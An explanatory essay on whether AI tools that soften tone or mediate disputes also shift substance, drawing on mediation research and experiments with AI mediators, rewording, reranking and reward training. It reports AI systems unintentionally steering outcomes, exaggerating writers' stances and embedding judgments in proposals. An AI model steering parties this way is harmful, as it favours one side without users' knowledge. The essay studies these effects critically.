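An assistant needs a definition of civility, but scholars disagree on what it should be. Carstens and Friess compare several proposals. One defines incivility as an unnecessarily disrespectful tone, which in practice includes vulgar language. Papacharissi warns that treating mere rudeness as incivility may stifle heated debate. On that view, the term should cover behavior that threatens a democratic society, especially attacks on participants' social groups.

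The assistant's definition of incivility determines whose letter it corrects. If it judges by tone, it would reword a tenant's "You stole my deposit and you know it" but might leave a landlord's courteous remark that people from the tenant's country seldom keep a flat clean. By Papacharissi's standard, the tenant is merely rude and the landlord is uncivil. Polishing the landlord's remark could even make it worse, since an onlooker might then take it for a reasonable observation.

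Tools for identifying good reasoning can be selective too. Carstens and Friess discuss argument mining, which uses software to pick out the claims and reasons in a text. The software may discard stories and questions as non-argumentative. A tenant who describes borrowing from relatives to pay the next deposit has given the landlord a reason to hurry, but the software might not recognize it.

Carstens and Friess argue that developers should do more than check how a tool's outputs depend on its inputs. If developers can predict that a tool will exclude people who already have less power, ignoring this shows "objectionable indifference". Besides treating tenants and landlords alike, a developer would have to ask who is likely to write the angry letters and what those people lose when the tool removes the anger.

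Bringing the parties closer together isn't always neutral either. Hruschka and Appel cite Kreiss and McGregor's observation that polarization can increase because a marginalized group is claiming equal power. Calming such a conflict can protect the group that already has the power. Hruschka and Appel therefore chose issues on which they considered movement towards the middle legitimate, and they warn that a depolarizing chatbot could make the views of a minority's oppressors seem worthwhile. Similarly, on a smaller scale, if a landlord owes a tenant the full deposit, moving them both towards the middle favours the landlord.

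### Five million tweets

Rude and polite people also tend to talk about different things. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, a University of Warwick working paper, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) simulated stricter moderation of 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of American users. They used Google's Perspective tool to score each tweet's toxicity from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of users who would judge the tweet toxic. Then they deleted the most toxic tweets and measured how much the remaining collection differed from the original.

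For this they converted the tweets into embeddings and calculated the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. If the embeddings before and after deletion have averages μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, which describe their spread, the standard formula for normal distributions is

D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[det Σ / √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂)], where Σ = (Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2

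The first term grows when the average tweet changes, and the second when the spread changes. If the two distributions are identical, D is 0.

Deleting every tweet that scored above 0.8 removed 3% of the collection. This changed the collection about as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random, which removed twice as many tweets. Deleting the same number of tweets at random had no effect. The topic of insults against political figures lost the largest share of its tweets, and tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter also disappeared at high rates. About 96% of the change was in the spread of the tweets' content, so deletion mainly narrowed the range of what people said.

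Some of this change could simply reflect the missing swear words. Habibi and colleagues therefore repeated the test after removing the embedding directions that distinguish toxic tweets from polite paraphrases. The changes were somewhat smaller but still substantial, so deleting rude tweets removes subject matter as well as rudeness.

When GPT-4o mini reworded the tweets that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, their average score fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and the collection changed less than when the researchers deleted the same tweets. The advantage of rewording was small for the most toxic tweets, some of which contained only insults, and limited in topics where toxic language was common and closely tied to the vocabulary. Deposit disputes may be similar, because "stole" is part of their basic vocabulary.

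Rewording a tweet looks good partly because the alternative is deleting it. In one published example, a writer called Mexico's leaders "pigs", among other things, and GPT-4o mini changed this to say they were "making poor choices". In another, it replaced accusations of specific crimes against Muhammad with the statement that people have described him "in various ways", so a reader of the new version can't tell what the writer claimed. A third tweet sarcastically thanked the Auschwitz museum for its hospitality to Jews. GPT-4o mini removed an obscene insult but kept the sarcasm, which made the message more polite but still hateful.

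Habibi and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.97 between the original tweets and the rewordings, but as with van Nuenen's stories, a high score doesn't show that the rewordings kept the original claims.

### Reasons to soften the tone anyway

A developer can answer some of these objections by aiming for understanding rather than agreement. *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (2024) cites Scudder's idea of democratic listening, which people do "for the sake of considering what others have to say". A landlord can consider the tenant's case, feel respected and still refuse to pay. The chatbot experiments suggest this aim is realistic, because the receptive manner improved feelings without a detectable extra effect on positions. But an assistant can also write "I see your point" for a tenant who has barely read the landlord's letter, and the landlord then feels understood by someone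 who hasn't considered the landlord's case.

The tenant can also decline the rewording. This defense works better for tone than for claims, because a writer notices a friendlier tone more easily than a missing accusation. It doesn't solve the problem of unequal effects, because neither the landlord nor an adviser who sees only the final version has a say in how the tenant's letter sounds.

Leaving hostile messages unchanged also has drawbacks. Habibi and colleagues cite research showing that toxic language can disproportionately silence minorities. In a private dispute, a tenant who receives an abusive reply may give up the deposit rather than write again, and the landlord would then keep the money without having to justify any deductions. Softening the reply would change the result of the dispute, but it would also give the tenant's claim a chance to be answered on its merits.

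## Can a mediator between two sides avoid steering the outcome?

A mediator can influence a settlement without rewording anyone's message, for example by asking about the stain on the carpet but not asking to see the cleaning bill. Human mediators faced this problem long before AI existed, and researchers have recorded how they handle it.

### What human mediators promise

Mediators usually commit to impartiality, which means they don't take sides, and to self-determination, which means the parties, not the mediator, decide how the dispute ends.

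The legal scholar Leonard Riskin distinguished two styles of mediation in the 1990s. A *facilitative* mediator helps the parties talk and lets them find their own solutions. An *evaluative* mediator also assesses the case or suggests solutions. In the deposit dispute, a facilitative mediator might ask the tenant and the landlord what would settle the matter, while an evaluative one might tell them that a court would probably return most of the money. Facilitative mediation seems to influence only the process, while evaluative mediation clearly influences more than that.

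The two norms can conflict with fairness when one party is much stronger. If the mediator stays out of the substance, the stronger party may get whatever it wants. *Selective Facilitation* (Greatbatch and Dingwall, 1989) describes how writers on divorce mediation struggled with this. One textbook separated impartiality in running the sessions from neutrality about the result. But it still gave mediators a duty to identify "patently unjust" settlements and advise the weaker party to reject them, which requires a view on what would be just.

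Some scholars wanted mediators to give up neutrality altogether. Lawrence Susskind argued that mediators in environmental disputes should care about people not represented at the table, gains that both sides have missed, and a settlement's long-term effects on others. *Mediation Theory and Practice* (1981), a reply to Susskind, objected that without a commitment to neutrality, nobody can predict what a mediator will do. *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality* (Mulcahy, 2001) partly agreed with Susskind, suggesting that a standard of neutrality could make existing inequalities worse.

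The objection about predictability is stronger for AI mediators. A tenant can ask a human mediator about their background, but can't easily find out what priorities a developer has given a model.

### Two houses in a divorce

Greatbatch and Dingwall studied tape recordings of 45 sessions from 15 cases at a British divorce mediation service. Their article analyzes about 13 minutes of one session in detail. The couple, whom they call Paul and Hazel, had agreed on custody, visits and child support but not on what to do about the family home. Hazel wanted to stay there with their two small children. Paul, who was sleeping at his sister's, wanted to sell it to buy a place of his own. He also wanted to sell the couple's second house, which they rented out.

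When the mediator heard about the second house, she asked Paul whether he could live in it. He said it had tenants. She asked whether he could get them out, and later whether he would consider one house each an equal split. Paul pointed out that the family home was worth much more. The mediator then wondered aloud whether Hazel was entitled to a larger share, because her father had paid off the mortgage.

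The mediator never explored Paul's proposal in this way. She didn't ask what the two houses would fetch, or what he and Hazel could each buy with the money. When Paul said he worried about how Hazel would afford to run the house, because it affected the children, the mediator answered that he was "not proposing to take their home away". Paul could hardly disagree without sounding like a bad father. The mediator then asked Hazel, but not Paul, whether she was willing to go ahead with the child support and leave the houses for later. The mediator offered to write up a summary and soon closed the session.

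Greatbatch and Dingwall call this *selective facilitation*. The mediator gave the two sides many chances to discuss one outcome and almost none to discuss the other. The researchers distinguish this from managing the agenda, which includes opening and closing the session, keeping people on topic and making sure both sides get to speak. A mediator can do all of that without favoring an outcome.

The mediator said almost nothing openly partisan. She put her preferred solution as a question or a possibility, so if Paul had accused her of bias, she could have replied that she was only exploring options. Greatbatch and Dingwall describe this as formal neutrality without substantive neutrality. Her bias lay mostly in the questions she didn't ask, so someone who checked the transcript for biased sentences would find little to object to.

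Greatbatch and Dingwall say that the mediators in their sample often favored particular outcomes, but all the recordings came from three mediators at one service. They don't claim that the couple in this case would have reached a different result if the mediator had explored a sale. They also don't accuse her of acting unethically, since she supported the spouse mediators would normally see as weaker, and arguably the children too.

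Paul never agreed to take the second house. But Hazel was already living in the family home, so leaving the question open gave her what she wanted for the time being. A landlord who already holds the deposit would benefit in the same way if a mediator courteously ended the session without a decision.

### Who speaks first, and who gets sympathy

The order in which people tell their stories can also bias a mediation. *Practice and Paradox* (Cobb and Rifkin, 1991) drew on more than 30 recorded sessions from community mediation programs in western Massachusetts. In 24 of 30 cases, the second person to speak simply denied or refuted the first person's story.

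According to *Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002), Cobb and Rifkin thought this mattered because the first speaker presents themselves as good and the other person as bad, and the mediator's questions then tend to follow the issues in that story. The second speaker ends up answering accusations instead of making their own case. Who speaks first therefore determines whether the session is about a landlord who keeps other people's money or a tenant who ruined a carpet.

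An AI mediator could reduce this problem by collecting both accounts in private before responding to either. It would still have to decide which account to use to frame its first message to both parties.

Garcia and colleagues analyzed a small-claims hearing in which a party directly accused the mediator of bias, which rarely happens. Sheila said she had lent Doreen a CD player and $250. Doreen denied borrowing the money or having the player. The mediator first asked Sheila what had been going on, but she invited Doreen to respond to Sheila and to tell what happened "as she sees it". The mediator also remarked more than once on how stressful the affair must be for Sheila. Doreen asked why nobody had said this to her. The mediator insisted that she wasn't taking sides, the two of them argued, and the mediator ended the hearing.

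Garcia and colleagues don't try to establish whether the mediator was biased. They suspect that she was trying to help Sheila, who seemed less able to take part because she fidgeted and avoided eye contact at the start. Mediators call this *empowerment*. They seldom announce it, so the other party sees only that someone else is getting more attention.

Expressing sympathy would normally count as part of the process. In this hearing it also bore on the substance, because Doreen's defense was that there had been no loan. Telling Sheila how stressful it must be to wait for her money comes close to accepting that Doreen owes it. An AI mediator that wrote "It must be upsetting to lose your deposit" to a tenant would have the same problem if the landlord said the tenant had forfeited it.

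Giving each party the same sentence of sympathy would avoid Doreen's complaint but not the underlying difficulty, which is that parties need different kinds of help. In *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, Feer (1992) disputes a theory by Rifkin, Millen and Cobb. The theory holds that neutrality combines impartiality with "equidistance", roughly staying equally close to both sides, and that these two demands contradict each other. Whatever the right definition of neutrality, Sheila's mediator could have explained openly why she was helping Sheila and asked whether Doreen needed help too, as Garcia and colleagues suggest.

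### What questions and proposals do to agreements

Case studies can show how a mediator steers, but not how often the steering matters. Two studies for the Maryland courts looked at larger numbers of real mediations. Observers recorded what mediators did during the sessions, and researchers compared this with surveys and court records. The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) covered small claims, and the Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation* covered 135 disputes between parents.

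Both studies distinguished between *reflecting*, where the mediator repeats back the feelings and interests a party has expressed, and *eliciting*, where the mediator asks the parties to suggest solutions and say how those would work for them. They also looked at mediators who offered their own opinions and solutions, and at time in *caucus*, when the mediator meets one side alone.

| More of this technique | Small claims | Custody |
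|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | No clear link with agreement; parties more often said the other had taken responsibility and apologized | Agreement less likely; parties better able to work together |
| Eliciting | Agreement more likely; fewer returns to court to enforce it | Agreement more likely; parties better able to work together |
| Offering opinions and solutions | No clear link at first; months later, parties less satisfied with the outcome | No clear links |
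| Caucus | No clear link with agreement; parties felt more pressured | Parties more hopeless, but more likely to say the mediator didn't take sides |

Reflecting is the technique that comes closest to changing only the tone, yet in custody cases the parents who got more of it were less likely to settle. Perhaps it made them clearer about what they wanted and less willing to give way, or perhaps mediators did more reflecting when parents disagreed most. *What works in alternative dispute resolution*, a journal article on the small-claims research, describes that research as quasi-experimental, and nobody assigned techniques to cases at random. The small-claims analysis allowed for how complex and hostile the cases were, which helps but can't rule out explanations like the second one.

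If reflecting does reduce agreements, it changes the substance of some disputes even though it looks purely procedural. When parents don't reach an agreement, a judge decides, and that suits one parent better than the other.

The studies also give a practical reason to prefer questions to proposals. Eliciting was the only technique associated with more agreements in either study, while offering solutions didn't help. A broader tally from the Supreme Court of Ohio, which counts large and small effects equally, is more favorable to proposals. Of 42 findings on whether mediators affected settlement by recommending terms or giving opinions, 19 were positive, 21 showed no effect and two were negative. For pressing the parties, 11 of 30 findings on settlement were positive and five were negative. On the parties' perceptions and relationships, six of 13 findings for pressing were negative and only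 one was positive. None of the findings for eliciting were negative, but there were only 11.

These figures don show who gained. A technique could raise the settlement rate without changing the balance between tenants and landlords, or it could do so by persuading tenants to accept less. The parties' opinions of the mediator don't show who gained either. In custody cases, parents who spent more time in private meetings with the mediator tended to see the mediator as more even-handed, although neither parent could hear what the mediator told the other.

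In the custody study, mediators who enforced ground rules also tended to explain one parent to the other and to argue for one parent's ideas, so the researchers grouped these acts as "directing". Mediators who manage the process evidently tend to intervene in the substance too. More directing went with more hostile court filings over the following year.

### An AI mediator that knows both sides' priorities

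Hale and Gratch put AI and human mediators into the same simulated dispute. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller replies that the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can argue about a refund, the two reviews and apologies.

The 164 sellers were people recruited online. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every buyer, so that buyers would be angry often enough for a mediator to be needed. Of the sellers, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The human mediators were also recruited online and had no professional training. They earned a bonus only if the parties reached a deal, and a bigger one if the deal captured more of the available joint gains.

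In the AI version, a small model, GPT-5 mini, read each new message and rated from one to ten whether to step in. If the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. Human and AI mediators stepped in about equally often, with 6.2 interventions per dispute for humans and 7.1 for the AI.

Hale and Gratch told the AI mediator to be "neutral" and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement". But they also gave human and AI mediators a list of reasons to intervene, including "unreasonable demands" that the other party couldn't possibly meet. A mediator can spot an insult without knowing what the dispute is about, but has to form a view of the case to decide that a demand is unreasonable. For example, asking for a full refund and an apology is fair if the seller did send the wrong jersey, but may be too much if the buyer misread the listing.

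The mediators could also see how much each side cared about each issue. Before the dispute, the sellers had divided 100 points among the four issues, and the AI buyer had a fixed allocation that put 57 points on the refund. A mediator with this information knows where each side is likely to give way, while most real mediators have to work that out.

#### Calmer sellers

Hale and Gratch measured emotion by having another model, GPT-4.1, label the sellers' messages just before and just after each intervention. The share of anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator intervened. Human mediators produced no significant fall.

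People may calm down after a heated moment even without a mediator, so a drop after one steps in would prove little on its own. To check for this, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. There was no significant drop at those points either, and the pattern differed significantly across the three groups (p = 0.01).

The model's emotion labels are a weaker part of the evidence, because people who rated a sample of the same messages agreed with the model moderately on anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all on sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). For anger alone, the difference between the groups just missed significance (p = 0.07). The AI mediator probably calmed sellers somewhat, but "negative emotion" here includes two emotions that the model could not reliably detect.

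Calmer sellers didn't clearly settle more often. The parties walked away in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

#### More trades

After 38% of the parties' messages, the AI mediator stepped in with a suggested trade-off. For human mediators the figure was 7%. Trade-offs can help when the parties care about different things. Hale and Gratch measured the scope for this as *integrative potential*, which compares the buyer's list of priorities **b** with the seller's list **s**:

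IP = 1 − (**b** · **s**) / (|**b**| |**s**|)

The formula gives 0 when both sides divide their points in the same proportions, and rises towards 1 as their priorities diverge. The buyer's 100 points were 57 for the refund, 14 for keeping the buyer's own review, 16 for removing the seller's review and 13 for an apology. Suppose a seller puts 70 points on getting the buyer's review removed and 10 on each of the other issues. The formula then gives about 0.59. If the buyer gets a full refund, both reviews come down and nobody apologizes, the buyer scores 57 + 16 = 73 and the seller 70. Both do much worse if they split the refund and leave both reviews up, with the buyer scoring 42.5 and the seller 15.

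For a seller with the average priorities in the experiment, the potential is only about 0.08, so the scope for good trades came from sellers who differed from the average. The AI mediator did better relative to the human one as this scope increased, but the result was only marginally significant for the two parties' combined points (p = 0.056). It was significant for the seller's points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). The two estimates were fairly close, so this doesn't establish that the AI mediator favored sellers, but anyone checking for neutrality would want a larger sample.

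The scoring also ignores who was right. A deal earns the same points whether or not the seller sent the wrong jersey, so a mediator that maximizes points treats justified and unjustified claims alike. *Shortcomings of neutrality in mediation* (Gibson, Thompson and Bazerman, 1996) defends something close to this approach. It argues that neutrality is hard to put into practice and that mediators should search for fully efficient agreements, which can't be improved for one side without making the other worse off. It also argues that mediators should help the parties think about fairness. Efficiency alone isn't enough in the deposit dispute, because if the parties care only about money, every way of dividing the $1,500 is efficient, including giving it all to the landlord.

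The AI mediator's proposals contained judgments about the dispute. Hale and Gratch print two examples, and in both, the full-refund option has the buyer pay for return shipping. That is reasonable if the buyer misread the listing, but a buyer who received the wrong jersey would expect the seller to pay. One message also suggested a 20% store credit, which wasn't among the options the parties had been given. Two messages can't establish a pattern, but they show how a friendly compromise can imply that one side is at fault.

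The human mediators made vaguer suggestions. One told the parties that both would have to make some compromises. Even this is a position, because it implies that neither side is entitled to everything it asks for.

Hale and Gratch suggest that AI mediators may be evaluative by default. Their experiment doesn't show whether the calming effect depends on this, because the AI mediator rarely did only one thing at a time. Its messages fitted an average of 3.1 categories, such as active listening, asking for clarification and suggesting a trade, compared with 1.1 for human mediators. Sellers may have calmed down because of the kind words or because the mediator suggested a way to settle the dispute. Testing a version that could listen and ask for clarification but not propose solutions would separate these two explanations.

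### AI systems that only ask questions

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested an AI system that prepares one party for a negotiation before the parties meet. Its instructions were to ask only questions that help people clarify their own preferences, and to avoid suggesting outcomes. Students imagined a conflict with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests, and spent eight to ten minutes with either the AI system or a professional mediator.

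The AI system affirmed what the students told it in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human rate of 18.9%. Students rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 with the AI system and fell by 0.36 with human mediators. The groups had only 20 and 18 students, so these figures are rough, and nobody went on to negotiate. But if the figures hold up, an interviewer can make people less willing to compromise just by agreeing with them.

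Bergen and Kraus treat the human pattern as the better one because flexibility helps people settle, but that pattern isn't neutral either. A tenant who leaves the preparatory chat caring less about the cleaning charge will probably accept a worse deal on it. If both parties become equally flexible, they may just settle sooner, but if only the tenant uses the service, the landlord benefits.

In a second study with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how likely the person's hopes were to come true. Affirmation dropped to 16.8%. But the new instructions replaced one kind of influence with another, because asking a tenant "What if your landlord sees this completely differently?" puts pressure on the tenant's position. The system's questions also affect the mediation that follows, because the system writes the human mediator a report recommending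 areas to focus on.

### AI systems that judge or draft

*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) made judging the dispute part of a mediator's task, even though the aim in online arguments is often just to stop people insulting each other. The researchers collected 737 heated Reddit discussions and had 12 models mediate. In a "judgment" step, the model identified unfair claims and points of escalation. In a "steering" step, it wrote a message to calm people down and guide them towards a resolution.

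Models that scored well on judgment also tended to score well on steering. This could mean that a mediator has to assess an argument in order to calm it. It could equally mean that more capable models do better at both tasks, especially as another model graded both. Li and colleagues' framework can produce a steering message with or without using the judgment, so comparing the two versions would directly test whether steering depends on judgment.

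Li and colleagues also estimated how people would respond to mediation, but they used a model to play the Reddit users. Insults and exclamation marks became less common afterward, while argumentativeness barely changed. This is roughly what we would expect if a mediator influenced only the process, with people still disagreeing but more politely. But simulated users are weak evidence of how angry people behave, and the study's measure of argumentativeness captured the balance between disagreement and politeness, not whether anyone kept their position.

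Other systems draft the agreement itself. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. It is designed to find common ground on social and political questions. According to Bergen and Kraus, it generates several candidate statements for a group and ranks them with a personalized *reward model*, which predicts how much each participant would like each one. Tessler and colleagues reported that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and that the participants' views moved closer together. The successful statements included dissenting views but respected the majority's position.

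Convergence is useful if the group wants a joint statement, but it also changes the substance of people's positions. It is hard to know how much of it comes from hearing the other participants and how much from reading a well-written draft. Respecting the majority is a reasonable rule for a citizens' assembly, but it can't be applied to one tenant and one landlord, and with ten landlords and one tenant it would unfairly favor the landlords because there are more of them.

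Ranking drafts by predicted approval could also reward stubbornness. Suppose a system scores each draft settlement by adding up the approval it expects from both sides, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Draft | Tenant | Landlord | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord returns everything | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| They split the deposit | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Landlord keeps everything | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The system would recommend the split even if the landlord had no right to any of the money. If the tenant were more easygoing and gave the last draft a 5, that draft would win with a total of 14, even though nobody had told the system to favor landlords. The Habermas Machine wasn't built for private disputes and doesn't have to add up scores this way, but any mediator that looks for what both sides will accept has to guard against this problem.

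Researchers sometimes count movement towards the AI's draft as success. Bergen and Kraus cite a 2025 study that compared AI facilitators and rated ChatGPT 4.0 the most effective at aligning participants' opinions with the proposals it had generated. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the AI mediator writes a preliminary solution before the simulated parties start to bargain. The parties can reject it, but they begin by discussing the mediator's idea instead of their own.

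### Four acts, from least substance to most

The acts of a mediator can be ranked by how much substance they usually carry:

| Act | Example in the deposit dispute | How it can steer |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling language | "Please both leave out the insults." | By correcting only one side, or by sympathizing with a grievance the other side disputes |
| Summarizing | "You disagree about whether the stain was there at move-in." | By deciding which claims belong to the dispute |
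| Choosing the next question | "Can you show us the cleaning invoice?" | By testing one side's case and not the other's |
| Proposing terms | "Would you both accept $750?" | By naming a result and making it the starting point |

Each act tends to give the mediator more choices about substance than the one before, but the order isn't strict. A summary that leaves out the tenant's main claim does more harm than a vague proposal to meet in the middle. The parties can also detect some choices more easily than others. Everyone notices a proposal of $750, but Paul may not have noticed that nobody had asked what his houses would fetch. Choosing questions can therefore be a more insidious way to steer than proposing terms, even though proposing terms involves more choices about substance.

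The case for having developers limit an AI mediator to calming the language of a dispute is that the parties would know what to expect. The mediator would not have to judge the stain, know anyone's priorities or apply a theory of a fair deal. Its rules could be short and public, such as asking whoever uses an insult to rephrase, and a tester could check whether it applied them equally. If the tenant and the landlord settled, they would have found the terms themselves. Leaving the terms to the parties matters more for an AI system than for a single human mediator, because one model's habit of suggesting an even split could affect thousands of deposits.

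Limiting a mediator to calming people has drawbacks, some of which hurt the weaker party. Such a mediator won't intervene when a tenant signs away money they are legally owed. It will also miss trades that would leave both sides better off, such as a full refund in exchange for removing a bad review. There is also little evidence that calming people is enough to settle disputes. Hale and Gratch's AI mediator did much more than that and still didn't significantly reduce the number of people who walked away.

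A mediator limited to softening language couldn't elicit solutions either, although eliciting them has the best record in the Maryland studies. One compromise is to let it ask both sides the same questions, written by someone in advance: "What would settle this for you?", "How would the other person's suggestion work for you?", "What evidence do you have?" These affect the substance much less than a question the model chooses after reading the case, because they don't depend on which outcome the model favors. The mediator would have asked Paul how a sale would work for him, and Hazel would have had to answer the same set of questions.

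Fixed questions can still favor the party with better records, usually the landlord, and they don't help a tenant who doesn't know the law. Telling the tenant about the Colorado rule on triple damages would help, but it would also strengthen one side's case during the mediation. A separate adviser who works openly for the tenant could explain the rule instead. Where no such adviser exists, a service has to choose between a mediator that lets a party lose because they don't know the law and one that steps in. If it chooses one that steps in, the service should tell both parties before they start that the mediator may comment on the law and propose terms.

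## Can a model be trained to change tone and leave the position alone?

Telling both parties what a mediator may do covers only the influence the service intends. Leakage is mostly unintended, and users rarely correct it, so developers have to reduce it in the model. They can write better instructions, have the model produce several versions and pick the most faithful one, or train it with a reward for keeping the author's meaning. Researchers have tried all three on political or online arguments, which are at least a rough guide to private disputes.

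### Telling the model to keep the stance

In Röttger and colleagues' main study, AI help made the British writers seem more extreme, which most of them disliked. The researchers tried to remove this side effect in a later experiment with 769 new writers, who each wrote about three propositions and got a different kind of AI help with each. Another 2,543 people rated the results.

For one proposition, the researchers added 113 words to the model's prompt, explaining that AI help tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and instructing the model not to distort the writer's stance. Readers still rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 6.2 points more extreme than the writers' own on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.4 points under the ordinary prompt. The 1.2-point difference between the prompts could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and even if it is real,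 the added text removed only about a sixth of the effect. One likely reason is that the model can't predict how readers will perceive its paragraph, which can keep every reason the writer gave and still sound more certain than the writer did.

Narrow requests have a similar problem. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked models for "minimal" edits to student essays based on an expert's comments, the models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Pronouns matter in a dispute because if "you kept my deposit" becomes "the deposit remains outstanding", the letter no longer identifies who is at fault.

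An instruction can also create a bias, intended or not, as with the slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in Grok's explanations of abortion posts. X publishes the prompt behind the feature, so the researchers could remove each of its four content guidelines in turn and see what changed. GPT-5.4 labeled each of Grok's claims as in favor of abortion, against it or neutral.

The researchers measured how much more often Grok backed one side's posts than the other's:

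support bias = P(claim against abortion | post against abortion) − P(claim in favor | post in favor)

A feature that backed both sides equally often would score 0. Grok scored 0.24, so its claims supported anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often than posts in favor. Adding the line about "challenging mainstream narratives" to the other three guidelines raised the score by 0.20. It was the only guideline that significantly raised both this score and a matching score for how often Grok contradicted a post.

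The line doesn't mention abortion, and it ends with an instruction to "remain objective", so a developer checking the prompt for bias could easily have missed it. The audit covers only one topic and posts from 2016, so it can't show how common such effects are. But a dispute assistant could easily have a similar problem. An instruction to "help users settle quickly" mentions neither tenants nor landlords, yet it might lead a model to soften demands for money, which in deposit disputes come mostly from tenants.

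### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also publish general rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists the first version's defaults, which included taking an objective point of view, not trying to change anyone's mind, and being helpful "without overstepping". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later principle, "Seek the truth together", under which models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and help people make their own decisions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks for balanced information and neutral wording on contested questions.

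These rules mainly concern a model's influence on its user. An assistant that softens a tenant's letter may have no agenda and may not change the tenant's opinion, but the landlord still reads a weaker claim. The default about not overstepping is the most relevant, because a tenant who asks for a calmer letter hasn't asked the assistant to change the demand.

OpenAI lets developers and users override most of its guidelines, so the owner of a rental portal may be able to give the model other priorities. The law may not prevent this either, since Tsirtsis and colleagues consider it unclear whether the EU's AI Act requires developers to check if their models push users' texts in one direction.

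### Choosing the most faithful version

Röttger and colleagues got better results with *reranking*, which means selecting among a model's outputs. The model wrote ten candidate paragraphs for another of each writer's propositions, and two reward models helped to choose one.

Both reward models were versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place a paragraph on a scale from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (in favor). The other used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. On new examples, the predictions were off by an average of about 6 and 9 points, respectively.

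If *p* is the predicted stance of a candidate and *w* that of the writer's own paragraph, the system calculated

δ = |p − 50| − |w − 50|

A positive δ means that the candidate seems more extreme than the writer, and a negative δ means that it seems more moderate. The system gave each candidate a penalty of 0.688 × |δ| if δ was positive and 0.448 × |δ| if δ was negative, then chose the candidate with the lowest penalty. The first weight is higher because more writers in the main study had objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate.

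Suppose that a writer's own paragraph would score 70, which is 20 points from the middle:

| Candidate | Predicted stance | Distance from 50 | δ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 35 | +15 | 10.3 |
| B | 52 | 2 | −18 | 8.1 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Candidate B beats A, although it is slightly further from the writer's position. Candidate C beats both, although it takes the opposite side, because the formula compares only distances from the middle. This flaw probably did little harm in the experiment, because a model that has the writer's reasons will rarely argue the opposite side. It could matter more for an assistant that takes sarcasm literally, as Ministral did with the climate post. Comparing *p* with *w* directly would solve the problem.

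Reranking reduced the added extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% under the ordinary prompt.

The likely explanation is that reranking also removed changes the writers had welcomed:

| Readers' impression of the writer or text | Correlation with seeming extreme | How much reranking reduced the AI's effect |
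|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.60 | 27.3% |
| Clear | 0.52 | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable | 0.28 | 16.7% |

Because these impressions are correlated, a system that chose less extreme paragraphs also tended to choose less confident and less clear ones. Across the other impressions, the more closely a quality was correlated with extremity, the more reranking reduced it (r = 0.72).

Röttger and colleagues think this trade-off may be hard to resolve fully, but it needn't be as steep as in their experiment. Longmont's form letter shows that a demand can be clear without sounding extreme. A system that scored clarity as well as stance could look for paragraphs that do well on both, though it might need more than ten candidates to find one. Some of the lost confidence may also be a correction, since AI help had made many unsure writers sound sure.

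The models drafted all of these paragraphs from bullet points, because AI help had exaggerated opinions most in that condition. None began as an angry letter, and nobody asked for more civility. An assistant that rewords a finished letter has less to invent and can score the author's actual words instead of predicting them from notes. Reranking might therefore work better for rewording, though the experiment didn't test this.

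### Rewarding polite rewrites

Reranking can only choose among the texts a model already produces, while *reinforcement learning* changes what the model produces. The model generates many answers, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, used this method to train a model to rewrite inappropriate online arguments in full. The main part of the reward was

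r = α · similarity + (1 − α) · appropriateness

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and α sets their relative weight. Suppose one rewrite keeps nearly all the content (similarity 0.9) but is still rude (appropriateness 0.3), while another keeps little (0.3) but is very polite (0.95). With α at 0.5, the first scores 0.6 and the second 0.625. Training will therefore favor the polite rewrite, because a gain in politeness can offset a loss of content.

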